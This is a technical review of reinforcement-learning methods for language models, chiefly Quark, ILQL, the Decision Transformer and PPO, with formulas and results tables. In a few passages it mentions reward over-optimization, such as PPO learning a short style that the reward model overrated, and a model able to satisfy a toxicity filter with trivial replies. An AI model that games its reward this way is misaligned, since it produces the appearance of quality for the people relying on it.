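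### Quantiles, sampling rounds and the KL penalty

Using more quantiles made the model less toxic but its language slightly worse. The top token covers the best third of the pool with three quantiles and the best ninth with nine, so adding quantiles makes the standard for that token stricter but leaves fewer examples that meet it.

With the number of gradient steps held at 8,000, more frequent sampling also reduced toxicity and made the text more varied. Perplexity first fell and then rose. Lu and colleagues think the larger pool initially reduced overfitting, and that the push for reward later began to reduce fluency. However, each extra round requires generating more text.

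The KL penalty had the smallest effect. The table compares Quark's exact penalty with no penalty and with an estimate based only on the sampled token, as in PPO.

| KL penalty | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.031 | 13.29 |
| Estimated | 0.194 | 0.038 | 13.86 |
| Exact | 0.194 | 0.035 | 12.72 |

The exact penalty had the best perplexity, but each variant was run only once, and the differences are small enough to come from the random seed. Raising β lowered perplexity and slightly raised toxicity, which suggests that the penalty had some effect in the experiments, although the version printed in the paper's code would have almost none.

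Ziegler and colleagues found that PPO can produce nonsense without a KL penalty. Quark has some protection because it only imitates text in its pool, which starts with the original model's writing. This protection can fail. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) trained a variant of Quark called ALT on the same toxicity task and needed the KL penalty to keep the model from producing harmless gibberish. Their loss also had an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many tokens and may have made gibberish more likely.

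### Repetition and the unlikelihood loss

Lu and colleagues also used Quark to reduce repetition in GPT-2 base (124 million parameters). Small language models often fall into loops under greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. In one published sample, a model fine-tuned on Wikipedia writes that the same officer was promoted to lieutenant colonel every year from 1951 to 1963.

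The reward was a diversity score,

(1 − rep₂) · (1 − rep₃) · (1 − rep₄),

where repₙ is the share of n-word sequences that duplicate another one in the text. Quark started from the fine-tuned model and used eight quantiles. Half of its new samples came from greedy decoding, so that the pool would contain plenty of repetition to learn from. Training took about 600 GPU-hours, six times as long as the toxicity task, although the model was much smaller.

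The main rival was the unlikelihood loss, which Sean Welleck, a co-author of Quark, had published with other colleagues in 2020. For each position i it needs a list Cᵢ of unwanted tokens, such as words that have already appeared. The loss, averaged over positions, is

−log p(xᵢ | x₍<i₎) − α · Σ log(1 − p(c | x₍<i₎)),

where the sum runs over the tokens c in Cᵢ. The first term is ordinary next-token training. The second is close to zero when an unwanted token is improbable and grows as its probability rises. At α = 1, an unwanted token with a probability of 1% adds 0.01 to the loss, and one with a probability of 90% adds 2.3.

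In the results below, perplexity measures how well each model predicts real Wikipedia text, and the human rating measures overall quality on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training | Repeated two-word sequences | Diversity | Perplexity | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69% | 0.04 | 24.23 | 1.96 |
| Unlikelihood | 24% | 0.61 | 28.57 | 3.00 |
| Quark | 40% | 0.35 | 26.22 | 2.77 |
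| Quark with unlikelihood | 19% | 0.67 | 27.97 | 3.87 |

Unlikelihood training beat Quark on diversity, even though diversity was Quark's training reward. The unlikelihood signal is much more precise because it identifies the tokens to avoid at each position, while Quark gets one score for the whole text. Quark did slightly better on MAUVE (0.74 against 0.69), an automatic measure of how closely generated text resembles human writing.

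Combining Quark with unlikelihood training beat either method alone on diversity, MAUVE and all the human ratings. Its overall rating of 3.87 was close to the 4.07 that raters gave real Wikipedia text. Lu and colleagues found this surprising, but unlikelihood corrects individual tokens, while Quark corrects complete passages that the model wrote itself. Quark trains with an ordinary language-modelling loss, so adding another term is easy. The experiment had no PPO baseline, so it is unclear whether PPO would have gained as much from the same addition.

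### When conditioning on reward fails

Quark's top token represents the best quantile of the text sampled so far, and no token represents anything better. If the model never writes a good text by chance, Quark has nothing to label as good. This was not a serious obstacle when reducing toxicity, because most of GPT-2's text is already harmless.

The Decision Transformer conditions on a number, so a user can request a higher reward than any in the data. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective does not constrain what the model does when it extrapolates in this way.

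Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when conditioning is guaranteed to succeed. With unlimited data, conditioning reweights each action by how often the requested return (the total reward) followed it. Suppose the data contain that return with probability at least α from every starting point, and each action has its usual result except with probability at most ε. If the target is also reduced by each reward as it arrives, the achieved return falls short of the requested one by at most

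ε · (1/α + 2) · H²,

where H is the number of steps. In a fully deterministic setting ε is zero and conditioning works perfectly, provided that the requested return occurs in the data at all.

Conditioning on return fails when outcomes depend on chance, because a lucky result gets the same label as one earned by a good choice. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a gambling example with three actions, which the data-collecting policy chooses equally often. The safe action always pays 1. One of the two gambles pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. Among the recorded games that paid exactly 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used this gamble. A model conditioned on a return of 1 copies those proportions and earns −0.17 on average, although the safe action would earn 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the gamble's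 losses are labelled −6 and so don't affect which actions the model learns to associate with a return of 1.

Toxicity training mostly avoids this problem because the score depends only on the text, and the model generates every token of the continuation. Luck matters more when human ratings are noisy, or in a conversation, where the outcome depends partly on what the other person says.

Quark's other weakness in this theory is coverage, because the guarantee requires the requested return to be available after every prompt. Quark ranks the replies to all prompts together, so its training data may contain no replies with the top token for a very provocative prompt. Abadal Lloret and colleagues met a version of this problem when they used Quark to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts. They had to compute quantiles separately for each post, and call this change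 crucial for training.

Coverage can also shrink very quickly as tasks get longer. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task of H steps in which learning the better first move requires examples with at least H/2 good actions. The policy that collects the data takes each good action one time in ten, so with H = 20, such an example occurs less than once in 10 billion attempts. A method that learns a value for each step avoids this problem because it can combine good steps from different examples.

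### From reward tokens to written feedback

ALT replaced Quark's five tokens with phrases from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", whose meanings GPT-2 had already partly learned. Abadal Lloret and colleagues rescored the released Quark model with the 2023 version of Perspective and got an average maximum toxicity of 0.148, against 0.082 for ALT. The wording may have helped, but ALT also used the entropy bonus and made four times as many updates on smaller batches. It was also trained against the 2023 scorer, while Quark was trained against the 2022 version. Their claim that ALT's toxicity is 62% lower than PPO's is weaker still, because it uses PPO's score from 2022, and rescoring alone lowered Quark's score by a quarter.

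The summarization experiment compared Quark more directly with PPO, using a publicly available PPO model. GPT-4 preferred Quark's summaries to PPO's 36% of the time, while ALT tied with PPO at 50%. Yet the reward model gave Quark's summaries a higher average score than PPO's (3.52 against 3.38). This could be reward over-optimization, or GPT-4 may have favored PPO's summaries because they were longer. Quark and ALT used about a sixth as many training prompts as PPO, but they sampled 96 summaries for each prompt, so they did not generate less text.

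ALT failed when GPT-3.5 wrote free-form comments instead of choosing a fixed phrase. The comments sometimes contradicted each other about the same summary. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made free-form feedback work with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, and comments from GPT-5-nano. Its feedback-conditional policy learns to produce an answer given a question and the comment that the answer received. At test time, the policy receives a favourable comment before it answers, such as one describing the answer as correct and clear. Luo and colleagues hope that a model trained on mixed comments ("correct but wordy", "concise but wrong") can produce answers that are both correct and concise, which would be a more principled way to extrapolate than requesting an unusually high score.

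Training has an offline stage, followed by a loop much like Quark's. In the loop, the model generates answers conditioned on favourable comments, GPT-5-nano writes new comments, and the model trains on the results. The baselines were GRPO, which used scores from the same GPT-5-nano, and filtering, which trains only on correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

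| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Filtering, offline | 30.4% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline | 28.8% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline then online | 38.7% |
| GRPO | 38.4% |

Fresh samples accounted for 9.9 of the 11.7 points gained here, an even larger share than in Quark. Offline conditioning did slightly worse than filtering, so learning from bad answers as well as good ones didn't help at that stage. The final result was 0.3 points ahead of GRPO, but that lead means little because Luo and colleagues' own default settings reached only 35.3%.

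The offline model responded to its labels. On MATH500, one of the five benchmarks, it scored 68.5% after a favourable comment and 17.1% after a very unfavourable one, while the untrained model scored 63.8%. The online loop was sometimes unstable. When the favourable comments praised conciseness, the answers kept getting shorter and the training loss became erratic, so Luo and colleagues removed comments about length. GPT-5-nano gave the model lower scores than it gave GRPO, although their accuracy was similar, which suggests less over-optimization.

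Several 2026 methods combine conditioning with reinforcement learning. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all have the same score. To prevent this in agents that use software tools, *RC-GRPO* (2026) samples the answers in each group with different reward tokens so that their quality varies. Random tokens did little for Quark, but GRPO needs both good and bad answers to compare.

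Another approach, self-distillation, shows the model feedback on its own answer and then trains it to make the same improved predictions without the feedback. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, where it averaged 38.8% on eight benchmarks, against 39.6% for GRPO. The paper's own method reached 46.3%. It uses written feedback only when every answer to a question has failed, and learns from the retries mainly through GRPO. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) improved self-distillation by also training the model to make better use of feedback. This version beat standard reinforcement learning on science and programming questions, but standard reinforcement learning still did best on difficult mathematics and when training started from a base model.

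## Implicit language Q-learning and its original experiments

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) estimates the reward to expect after each possible next token and uses these estimates to adjust a language model's choices during generation. Quark instead attaches one label to a whole text, which does not show which words contributed to the score. Because ILQL is an offline method, its training avoids the slow sampling that PPO and Quark need.

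Charlie Snell and colleagues first posted implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) in June 2022 and published it as *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2023). They tested it with GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on the word game Wordle, dialogues about a hidden picture, and Reddit replies. The main experiments compare ILQL with other offline methods but not with PPO, so they can't show whether ILQL matches PPO.

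### From one score to a value for each token

ILQL treats writing as a series of actions, one per token. The state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and the new state s′ is the text with that token added. If the token ends a turn in a dialogue, s′ also includes the other speaker's reply. Sea-Snell writes in *Implicit Language Q Learning*, a code release on GitHub, that rewards in all the experiments came only after a complete turn, not after individual tokens.

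The Q-function therefore has to spread a late reward back over the tokens that led to it. It does this with the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r + γ · V(s′),

where r is the reward that comes straight after the token and γ is a discount factor, equal to 1 or slightly less. Take the made-up reply "Good point, you idiot", with a penalty of −1. The Q-function learns the penalty directly for the last word. The value of the unfinished text "Good point, you" then falls somewhat, because some of its continuations are insults, and this lowers Q for "you". The value of "Good" barely changes, since most replies that begin that way are harmless.

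Ordinary Q-learning sets V(s′) to the highest Q-value among all possible next tokens. This is risky when the data are fixed, because only a few of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary ever follow a given text in the data, so most of the Q-values are guesses. Taking the maximum selects the most inflated guess. If every token were worth 0 and the guesses had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest would be about 0.42. The Bellman equation then passes this error back to the previous token, where another maximum can add to it. An offline algorithm can't correct the error by trying the overrated token and seeing its true reward, as an online algorithm eventually would.

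### An expectile in place of the maximum

ILQL takes its solution from implicit Q-learning (IQL), a general offline method that Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, developed. IQL trains V separately, using only actions that occur in the data, and makes it lean towards the better ones. For each recorded token, let u = Q(s, a) − V(s). V minimizes the average of

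|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²,

in which 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. Tokens that are better than V have weight τ, and tokens that are worse have weight 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 the weights are equal, and the best V is the ordinary average. At τ = 0.9 an underestimate costs nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes V upwards. The resulting value is called the τ-expectile.

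Suppose that two outcomes are equally likely, one worth 0 and the other worth 1. The best value m balances the two pulls:

τ · (1 − m) = (1 − τ) · m,

and the solution is m = τ. Raising τ towards 1 therefore moves V towards the maximum, without ever asking for the Q-value of a token that the data do not contain.

The approach to the maximum is slower when good tokens are rare. If the outcome worth 1 has probability p, the expectile is τp / (τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p)), which gives these values:

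| Share of good tokens in the data | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

*From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which still builds on IQL, gives 0.7 as the typical τ. At that setting, V is only a little above the average unless good choices are fairly common. A very high τ makes V depend mostly on a few tokens with the highest Q-values, and some of those values are errors. In tests of the original IQL, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high τ reduced total return by 16.2%.

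Training both Q and V lets ILQL favor better tokens without overvaluing lucky outcomes. The Q-function minimizes an ordinary squared error, so it averages over whatever happens after a token, including the other speaker's answer. V is weighted towards better outcomes, but only over the choice of token. In the gambling example that Paster and colleagues used against return conditioning, a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise. ILQL's Q-function would value the gamble at its true average of −2.5, so the algorithm would choose the safe action. Applying the lopsided loss to the outcomes themselves would raise the gamble's estimated value to 0.3 at τ = 0.9.

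This account assumes that the data contain several continuations of the same text. Most long texts occur only once, so V(s) is learned from a single recorded token, and the expectile is just that token's value. The network can still learn something useful by treating similar texts alike, but only experiments can show how well this works.

### Keeping Q low for words nobody wrote

The expectile protects training from unreliable Q-values. It does not protect the finished system, which looks up Q for every token in the vocabulary each time it writes a word. ILQL therefore adds a second safeguard from conservative Q-learning (CQL), an older offline method. For each recorded token a, it adds to the loss

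λ · (log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. This is the usual next-token loss with Q-values in place of the language model's scores. With three tokens whose Q-values are all 0, the bracket equals log 3, or about 1.10. The gradient raises the recorded token's value by two units for every unit that it takes from each of the others.

As a side effect, the term raises Q for common words whether or not they lead to reward, so with a large λ the Q-function becomes a second language model. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, which applied ILQL to customer-service dialogue. They changed the term to keep the system close to the original model's predictions instead of the recorded tokens. Increasing the term's weight to about 0.05 improved performance, but increasing it further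 reduced performance.

### Writing with the values

IQL finishes by training a new policy. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it, that step is advantage-weighted regression. ILQL skips this step. It fine-tunes a language model on the data in the ordinary way and leaves it alone. When the system writes, it computes

log π₀(a | s) + β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))

for every token, rescales the results into probabilities and samples. Here π₀ is the supervised model and β is the strength of the push. A larger β means less restraint, the reverse of its meaning in PPO's KL penalty.

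Say the supervised model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their advantages are −1, 0.5 and 0. The table shows the result for two values of β.

| Token | Supervised model | Advantage | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.600 | −1 | 0.271 | 0.005 |
| Second | 0.300 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.952 |
| Third | 0.100 | 0 | 0.123 | 0.043 |

At β = 4 the first token's weight is 0.6 · e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.011, the second's is 0.3 · e² ≈ 2.217 and the third's stays at 0.1. Dividing each by the total of 2.328 gives the last column. V(s) is the same for all three tokens, so it cancels in the division. ILQL could therefore generate text without V, though it needs V to train Q.

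The same arithmetic shows why Q must stay low for words outside the data. If the supervised model would write a fourth token once in a million times, but the Q-function wrongly gave it an advantage of 3, its weight at β = 4 would be 0.16. The system would then choose it about 6.5% of the time, which is often enough to ruin a paragraph.

Sampling this way lets users trade fluency against reward by changing β after training, whereas changing the KL coefficient in PPO requires another training run.

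The formula also has the same shape as the ideal solution of PPO's objective. Write c for PPO's KL coefficient. The original model reweighted by exponentiated reward can produce a text one token at a time, with probabilities

π₀(a | s) · exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / c),

provided that V*(s) = c · log Σ π₀(a | s) · exp(Q*(s, a) / c). ILQL has β where this formula has 1/c, and an expectile where it has the logarithm. For two equally likely outcomes worth 0 and 1, with c = 0.25, V* is 0.83, the same as an expectile with τ = 0.83. If the good outcome has a probability of only 10%, V* is 0.46 and that expectile is 0.35. ILQL therefore aims near PPO's target but would miss it even with unlimited data, and the conservatism term moves it a little further away.

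### What ILQL costs to run

ILQL keeps three transformers in memory during training: the supervised model, the network that learns Q and V, and a slowly updated copy of that network. The copy supplies the values on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so that the network's training target doesn't change with every update. Training takes about twice as long. Sea-Snell recommends fine-tuning the supervised model first and starting the value network from its weights, though the code can also train both together.

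ILQL takes less compute to train than PPO, which usually needs four networks and has to generate text throughout training. However, ILQL takes more compute at inference, because the finished system must run two transformers for every token. This hardly matters for a research experiment on GPT-2, but in a system with many users, the extra compute for inference could soon exceed the compute saved in training.

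### Wordle and the value of planning further ahead

The main alternative to ILQL in these experiments was single-step reinforcement learning, which amounts to ILQL with τ = 0.5. V is then the average value of what people did in the data, and the Q-function describes how well the recorded players would do after each move. The system improves on their play only by sampling better moves. With a higher τ, the values are based on better play later in the game, and successive Bellman updates carry this effect back to earlier moves.

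Wordle illustrates the difference between single-step learning and ILQL. A player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word, and after each attempt coloured squares show which letters are right. Suppose the data contain two opening words, A and B, and each wrong guess scores −1. Games that open with B always total −4. After A, one second guess leads to a total of −2, but only 10% of players find it, and the rest finish at −5. The average after A is −4.7, so single-step learning opens with B. It would have played the better second guess after A, but it avoids A because most of the recorded players missed that guess. ILQL with τ = 0.9 values the position after A at −3.5, so it opens with A.

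At the typical τ of 0.7, ILQL values A at −4.38 and makes the same mistake as single-step learning. In this example, it chooses correctly only when τ is at least 0.82.

Snell and colleagues built a dataset of 20,000 synthetic games to bring out this effect, and ILQL beat single-step learning on it. The result shows that the advantage exists, but not how often it appears in ordinary text, because the dataset was designed to reveal a difference between the two methods.

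The rest of the Wordle set-up was designed for this kind of controlled test. Sea-Snell provides artificial players that range from one that only repeats earlier guesses to one that picks the most informative word still possible. A researcher can mix them to produce data of a chosen quality, or have bad games branch off from each move of a good one. The set-up also includes real games from Twitter, but shared Wordle results show only the coloured squares, so the researchers had to find words that fit the patterns.

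Before colouring each guess, the program draws the secret word at random from those that fit all the clues so far, instead of fixing it at the start. This makes almost no difference to the player, for whom every remaining word was equally likely anyway, but it means that the next result depends only on the known clues. It also shows how much luck matters. With 100 words left, a sensible guess is right 1% of the time, so a very short game usually reflects luck more than skill. Training only on the best games, or conditioning on a high score, would therefore imitate lucky players, whereas Q-learning averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes.

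### Questions about a hidden picture

In the Visual Dialogue task, the model asks questions about a picture it can't see, and another model answers them. Snell and colleagues added a penalty for yes/no questions, which are common in the training data, so the model had to move away from the behaviour it had seen most often. They found that ILQL generally outperformed the baselines on this task and the other two.

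Filtering is particularly weak on this task because it can only keep or discard whole dialogues. If 70% of the recorded questions were yes/no questions, only about six in a million ten-question dialogues would contain none, so a filter would have almost nothing to keep. A Q-function can learn from any dialogue that yes/no questions lose points and open questions don't, and a policy guided by it can then choose an open question every time. The Decision Transformer has much of the same problem as filtering because it needs dialogues with high total scores to imitate.

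The researchers tried increasingly severe versions of the penalty. Their example dialogues contain fewer yes/no questions as the penalty rises, which suggests that ILQL responds to the details of a reward and doesn't just improve overall at the game. But a model supplied the answers, so the scores measure success with that simulated partner and may not carry over to people.

### Reddit replies

For the Reddit task, a toxicity filter from OpenAI provided the reward. Planning several steps ahead probably matters less here than in a dialogue of many turns, because the model writes only a single reply. It can get most of the reward by steering away from an insult at the moment when one becomes likely.

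The Reddit results can't be compared with Quark's toxicity scores, because Lu and colleagues used a different scorer, Google's Perspective API. The models also differed in size, and Quark's model continued web text while the ILQL model wrote Reddit comments.

A perfect toxicity score wouldn't mean that the replies were good. A model that answered every comment with "Thanks!" would pass the filter perfectly, and nothing else in this reward would count against it. The supervised model inside the sampling formula keeps the text close to ordinary Reddit conversation, but its influence weakens as β grows. Sodhi and colleagues' results contain a mild example of this kind of problem. On one dataset, using ILQL to choose among candidate replies raised the measure it had trained on from 0.251 to 0.285, while METEOR, another measure of similarity to the human reply, fell from 0.383 to 0.366. METEOR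 did not fall on a second dataset.

Snell and colleagues argue that ILQL is well suited to rewards that depend on subjective judgement and so vary widely between similar comments. The algorithm's structure supports this, because if two raters disagree about the same joke, the Q-function learns a value between their scores, while a filter would keep the copy with the higher score and discard the other. Snell and colleagues also trained models to write comments that would get upvotes, using a learned predictor as one source of reward.

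### How stable ILQL was

Snell and colleagues also found ILQL generally more stable to train than the baselines in each setting. The main experiments didn't include a PPO run, so this finding doesn't extend to PPO.

ILQL's design gives some reason to expect an advantage over CQL in particular. Both push down the values of unrecorded tokens, but CQL relies on that alone to limit the values, whereas ILQL also uses the expectile. However, the original IQL can still perform poorly with bad settings. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* found four other changes that reduced performance about as much as a high τ, including a different learning rate for the policy (a loss of 14.4%) and leaving out reward normalization (17.2%).

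### ILQL and the Decision Transformer in customer service

Sodhi and colleagues later compared ILQL with the Decision Transformer in a different kind of dialogue, where the models wrote an agent's next reply in conversations about retail problems, travel and restaurant bookings, or cinema tickets. They used DistilGPT2, a compressed GPT-2 with 82 million parameters, and GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million. A reply earned a reward of 1 if it was close enough in meaning to the human agent's reply, according to an automatic measure, and 0 otherwise.

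They expected ILQL and the Decision Transformer to do about equally well. Q-learning helps most when different examples pass through the same state, because it can then join the good beginning of one to the good ending of another. This happens often in Wordle, where many sequences of guesses lead to the same clues. But every sequence of words in a written reply leads to a different state, so once two replies differ, they never reach a shared state where Q-learning could join them. Chance also plays no part, because the model writes every word of the reply.

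Sodhi and colleagues found ILQL more useful for judging replies than for writing them, so they had the fine-tuned base model write several candidates and used each method to pick the best. The table shows the share of chosen replies that earned the reward.

| Method used to choose | Retail | Cinema tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.251 | 0.388 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 0.266 | 0.426 |
| Decision Transformer | 0.257 | 0.442 |
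| ILQL | 0.285 | 0.439 |

ILQL was clearly ahead on retail conversations and level with the Decision Transformer on cinema tickets. It makes sense that a method built around a value function is good at ranking. Ranking is also safer than ILQL's usual way of generating text, because the base model writes every candidate sentence and an inflated Q-value for one strange word can't distort the text during generation.

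Sodhi and colleagues recommend the Decision Transformer as the practical choice for writing replies directly. They scored one reply at a time, which removes most of the situations in which conditioning on a return fails, so the recommendation may not carry over to tasks like Visual Dialogue, which involve many turns and another speaker's answers.

The experiments also compare filtering, which trains only on good examples, with conditioning, which trains on bad ones too. With 20% of the data, the Decision Transformer earned the reward on 17.0% of travel and restaurant replies, against 15.0% for filtered fine-tuning. With 80% of the data, filtering was slightly ahead, 17.9% to 17.1%. On retail conversations, the Decision Transformer did better at both sizes. Bad examples seem to help most when good ones are scarce.

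Unlike Snell and colleagues' main experiments, this study included PPO, though the comparison was with the Decision Transformer and not with ILQL.

| Method used to write | Retail | Travel and restaurants | Cinema tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.276 | 0.130 | 0.446 |
| PPO | 0.274 | 0.147 | 0.452 |
| Decision Transformer | 0.314 | 0.176 | 0.465 |

The Decision Transformer scored highest on all three datasets, but the PPO model it was compared with had learned very little. Sodhi and colleagues write that PPO improved on the base model, yet it scored slightly below the base model on retail conversations. They tried several KL coefficients there, and the best result they report was 0.279, barely above the base model's 0.276. They call PPO's training unstable because its reward went from 0.272 to 0.268 to 0.274 over five passes through the data. The reward barely changed, which looks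 more like a failure to learn than instability, and a better-tuned PPO might have done much better.

The difference in training time is easier to accept. One pass through the data took 1.95 hours with PPO, 1.24 hours with the Decision Transformer and 0.48 hours with filtered fine-tuning. Much of PPO's extra time went to generating and scoring replies.

Collecting fresh samples could still be worth that time. Sodhi and colleagues also ran Quark as an online version of the Decision Transformer that collects new replies after every pass. With 20% of the retail data, Quark and the Decision Transformer performed about equally well at first, but Quark was ahead by the fifth pass.

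## ILQL and PPO trained on human preference data

ILQL's original experiments had no PPO baseline, but in 2023 Havrilla and colleagues trained models with both algorithms to test their trlX library. They used two public datasets in which people had chosen the better of two texts: summaries of Reddit posts, collected by OpenAI, and replies from an AI assistant, collected by Anthropic. The summarization models had from 440 million to 20 billion parameters and the dialogue models from 160 million to 20 billion, so the smaller ones were about the size of GPT-2. ILQL performed nearly as well as PPO on both tasks.

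### Two ways to use the same comparisons

The PPO pipeline had three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on human-written summaries for the Reddit task and on the chosen replies for the dialogue task. The second stage trained a reward model to predict people's choices. As Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a walkthrough of the summarization task, explains, the reward model reads both texts and minimizes

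−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the chosen summary scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. In the third stage, the fine-tuned model wrote new answers and PPO trained it on the reward model's scores.

The best reward model was a version of GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, which matched people's choices on 72% of the dialogue test pairs. Havrilla and colleagues used it to train dialogue models of every size, so the smallest was trained with a reward model almost 40 times its size.

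ILQL needed only one stage because it learned directly from the preference labels, with a reward of +1 for each chosen answer and −1 for each rejected answer. For summaries, Havrilla and colleagues started ILQL from the pretrained model because fine-tuning it first brought little benefit.

ILQL still has to predict what people prefer. If people would choose a certain kind of answer 80% of the time, the expected reward for that kind of answer is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The Q-function has to learn this from the same comparisons that train a reward model, so its estimates can be wrong in similar ways.

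### Why +1 and −1 worked better than reward-model scores

Havrilla and colleagues also tried labelling ILQL's training answers with scores from the reward model. These scores can show how much better one answer is than another, but the simple labels of +1 and −1 gave better results on both tasks. The researchers attribute this to the reward model sometimes scoring the rejected answer above the chosen one, whereas the simple labels always agree with the human choice. The reward model got 28% of the dialogue test pairs wrong, though it probably made fewer mistakes on the pairs it had trained on.

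A second possible explanation is that the reward model's scores aren't comparable between prompts. Its loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding five points to both leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 2 may therefore be good for one Reddit post and poor for another. Weights & Biases' walkthrough corrects for this in PPO by subtracting the score of the human-written summary of the same post. Without such a correction, ILQL has to learn each prompt's arbitrary offset as well as the quality of the answers. The simple labels avoid the offset by marking one answer in every comparison as good and the other as bad, much like the separate quantiles for each post that Quark needed on Reddit summaries.

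### Win rates against supervised fine-tuning

Human annotators compared answers from each PPO and ILQL model with answers from an SFT model of the same size. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which they preferred the PPO or ILQL answer.

On dialogue, both methods had a win rate of at least 60% at all four sizes, including 160 million parameters. On summaries, PPO exceeded 70% at 6.9 billion and 20 billion parameters, and ILQL was slightly behind. For the smaller summarization models, Havrilla and colleagues write only that both methods had "greater than 10% win-rates" at most sizes. A win rate near 10% would mean losing most comparisons, so they probably mean 10 points above an even split. The exact win rates appear only in charts.

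They conclude that offline methods such as ILQL require less compute and are easier to implement but "still do not achieve the same performance as PPO". The summarization results reasonably support this, but the 60% threshold stated for dialogue doesn't show which method did better.

The dialogue result shows that ILQL learned something beyond imitation. The SFT baseline was a form of filtering because it trained only on the chosen replies, while ILQL also used the rejected ones. ILQL's summaries were distinctly shorter than those from PPO or SFT, and annotators often preferred them to the longer SFT summaries because the shorter ones covered the key points better.

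The annotators never compared ILQL with PPO directly. Suppose PPO beats the baseline 70% of the time and ILQL beats it 65% of the time. If a single quality score for each model determines how often it wins, as the reward model's loss assumes, PPO would beat ILQL about 56% of the time. But people may like the two models for different reasons, so the direct result could be quite different. Distinguishing 70% from 65% with reasonable confidence would also take about 700 comparisons for each method, and the paper doesn't report how many were made.

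PPO and ILQL also differed in their starting points and data. PPO began with a fine-tuned model, and its 200,000 dialogue prompts included synthetic ones written with the help of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. ILQL could use only conversations with labelled answers. Part of PPO's lead could therefore come from the extra fine-tuning or prompts.

### Later checks on the PPO models

Other researchers have since compared PPO with SFT on the Reddit summaries. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), which used GPT-4 as the judge, reports PPO win rates of 70.4% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 68.4% for Llama-2-7B, close to the trlX result. Human raters favored PPO less strongly in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which started from the SFT version of GPT-J that the trlX team had released. The raters preferred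 the SFT summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, so PPO won at most 57%. With only 122 responses, the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower, but 70% looks optimistic for that model.

The 6-billion-parameter PPO dialogue model released with trlX did badly in outside tests. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues could not find a prompt or sampling temperature that made it beat an untuned model with 2.8 billion parameters. In *Leftover Lunch* (2023), Baheti, Lu and colleagues scored the PPO model's answers with a separate reward model. Its answers averaged 37.1, compared with 50.3 for the answers that people had chosen and 45.4 for those they had rejected, and were less than a third as long.

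This doesn't directly contradict the win rate of at least 60%. A 52-billion-parameter model wrote the dataset's answers, so a 6-billion-parameter model could beat its SFT baseline and still lose to those answers. The released model may also differ from the one the annotators evaluated. Still, its very short answers suggest that PPO trained it toward a style that the reward model overrated. Its failure to beat a smaller untuned model is also hard to explain if training went well.

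Other online methods may also work better than PPO. *Back to Basics* (2024) compared several algorithms on the same two datasets with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. A plain policy gradient consistently beat PPO, and a variant called RLOO, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt, did better still. If PPO beat ILQL because it trained on fresh samples, a simpler online method might have beaten ILQL by more.

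### How much cheaper ILQL was

Havrilla and colleagues say that ILQL used a small fraction of PPO's compute, but they don't give matching training times. Their speed tests allow a rough estimate. ILQL took 286 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 76 GPU-hours, to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model to its best reward on the dialogue task. PPO processed 0.41 samples per second per GPU on a model of similar size. At that speed, the 9,000 steps of 128 samples that PPO used for dialogue would take about 780 GPU-hours, or about 195 if PPO used each sample in four of those steps.

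ILQL would then need between a tenth and two-fifths of PPO's compute. The speed test used different settings from the dialogue experiment, so the true ratio could lie outside this range. The estimate also omits the compute needed to train the reward model. trlX's *Examples* documents a PPO set-up in which one of the eight graphics cards only runs that model.

### Over-optimization and stability

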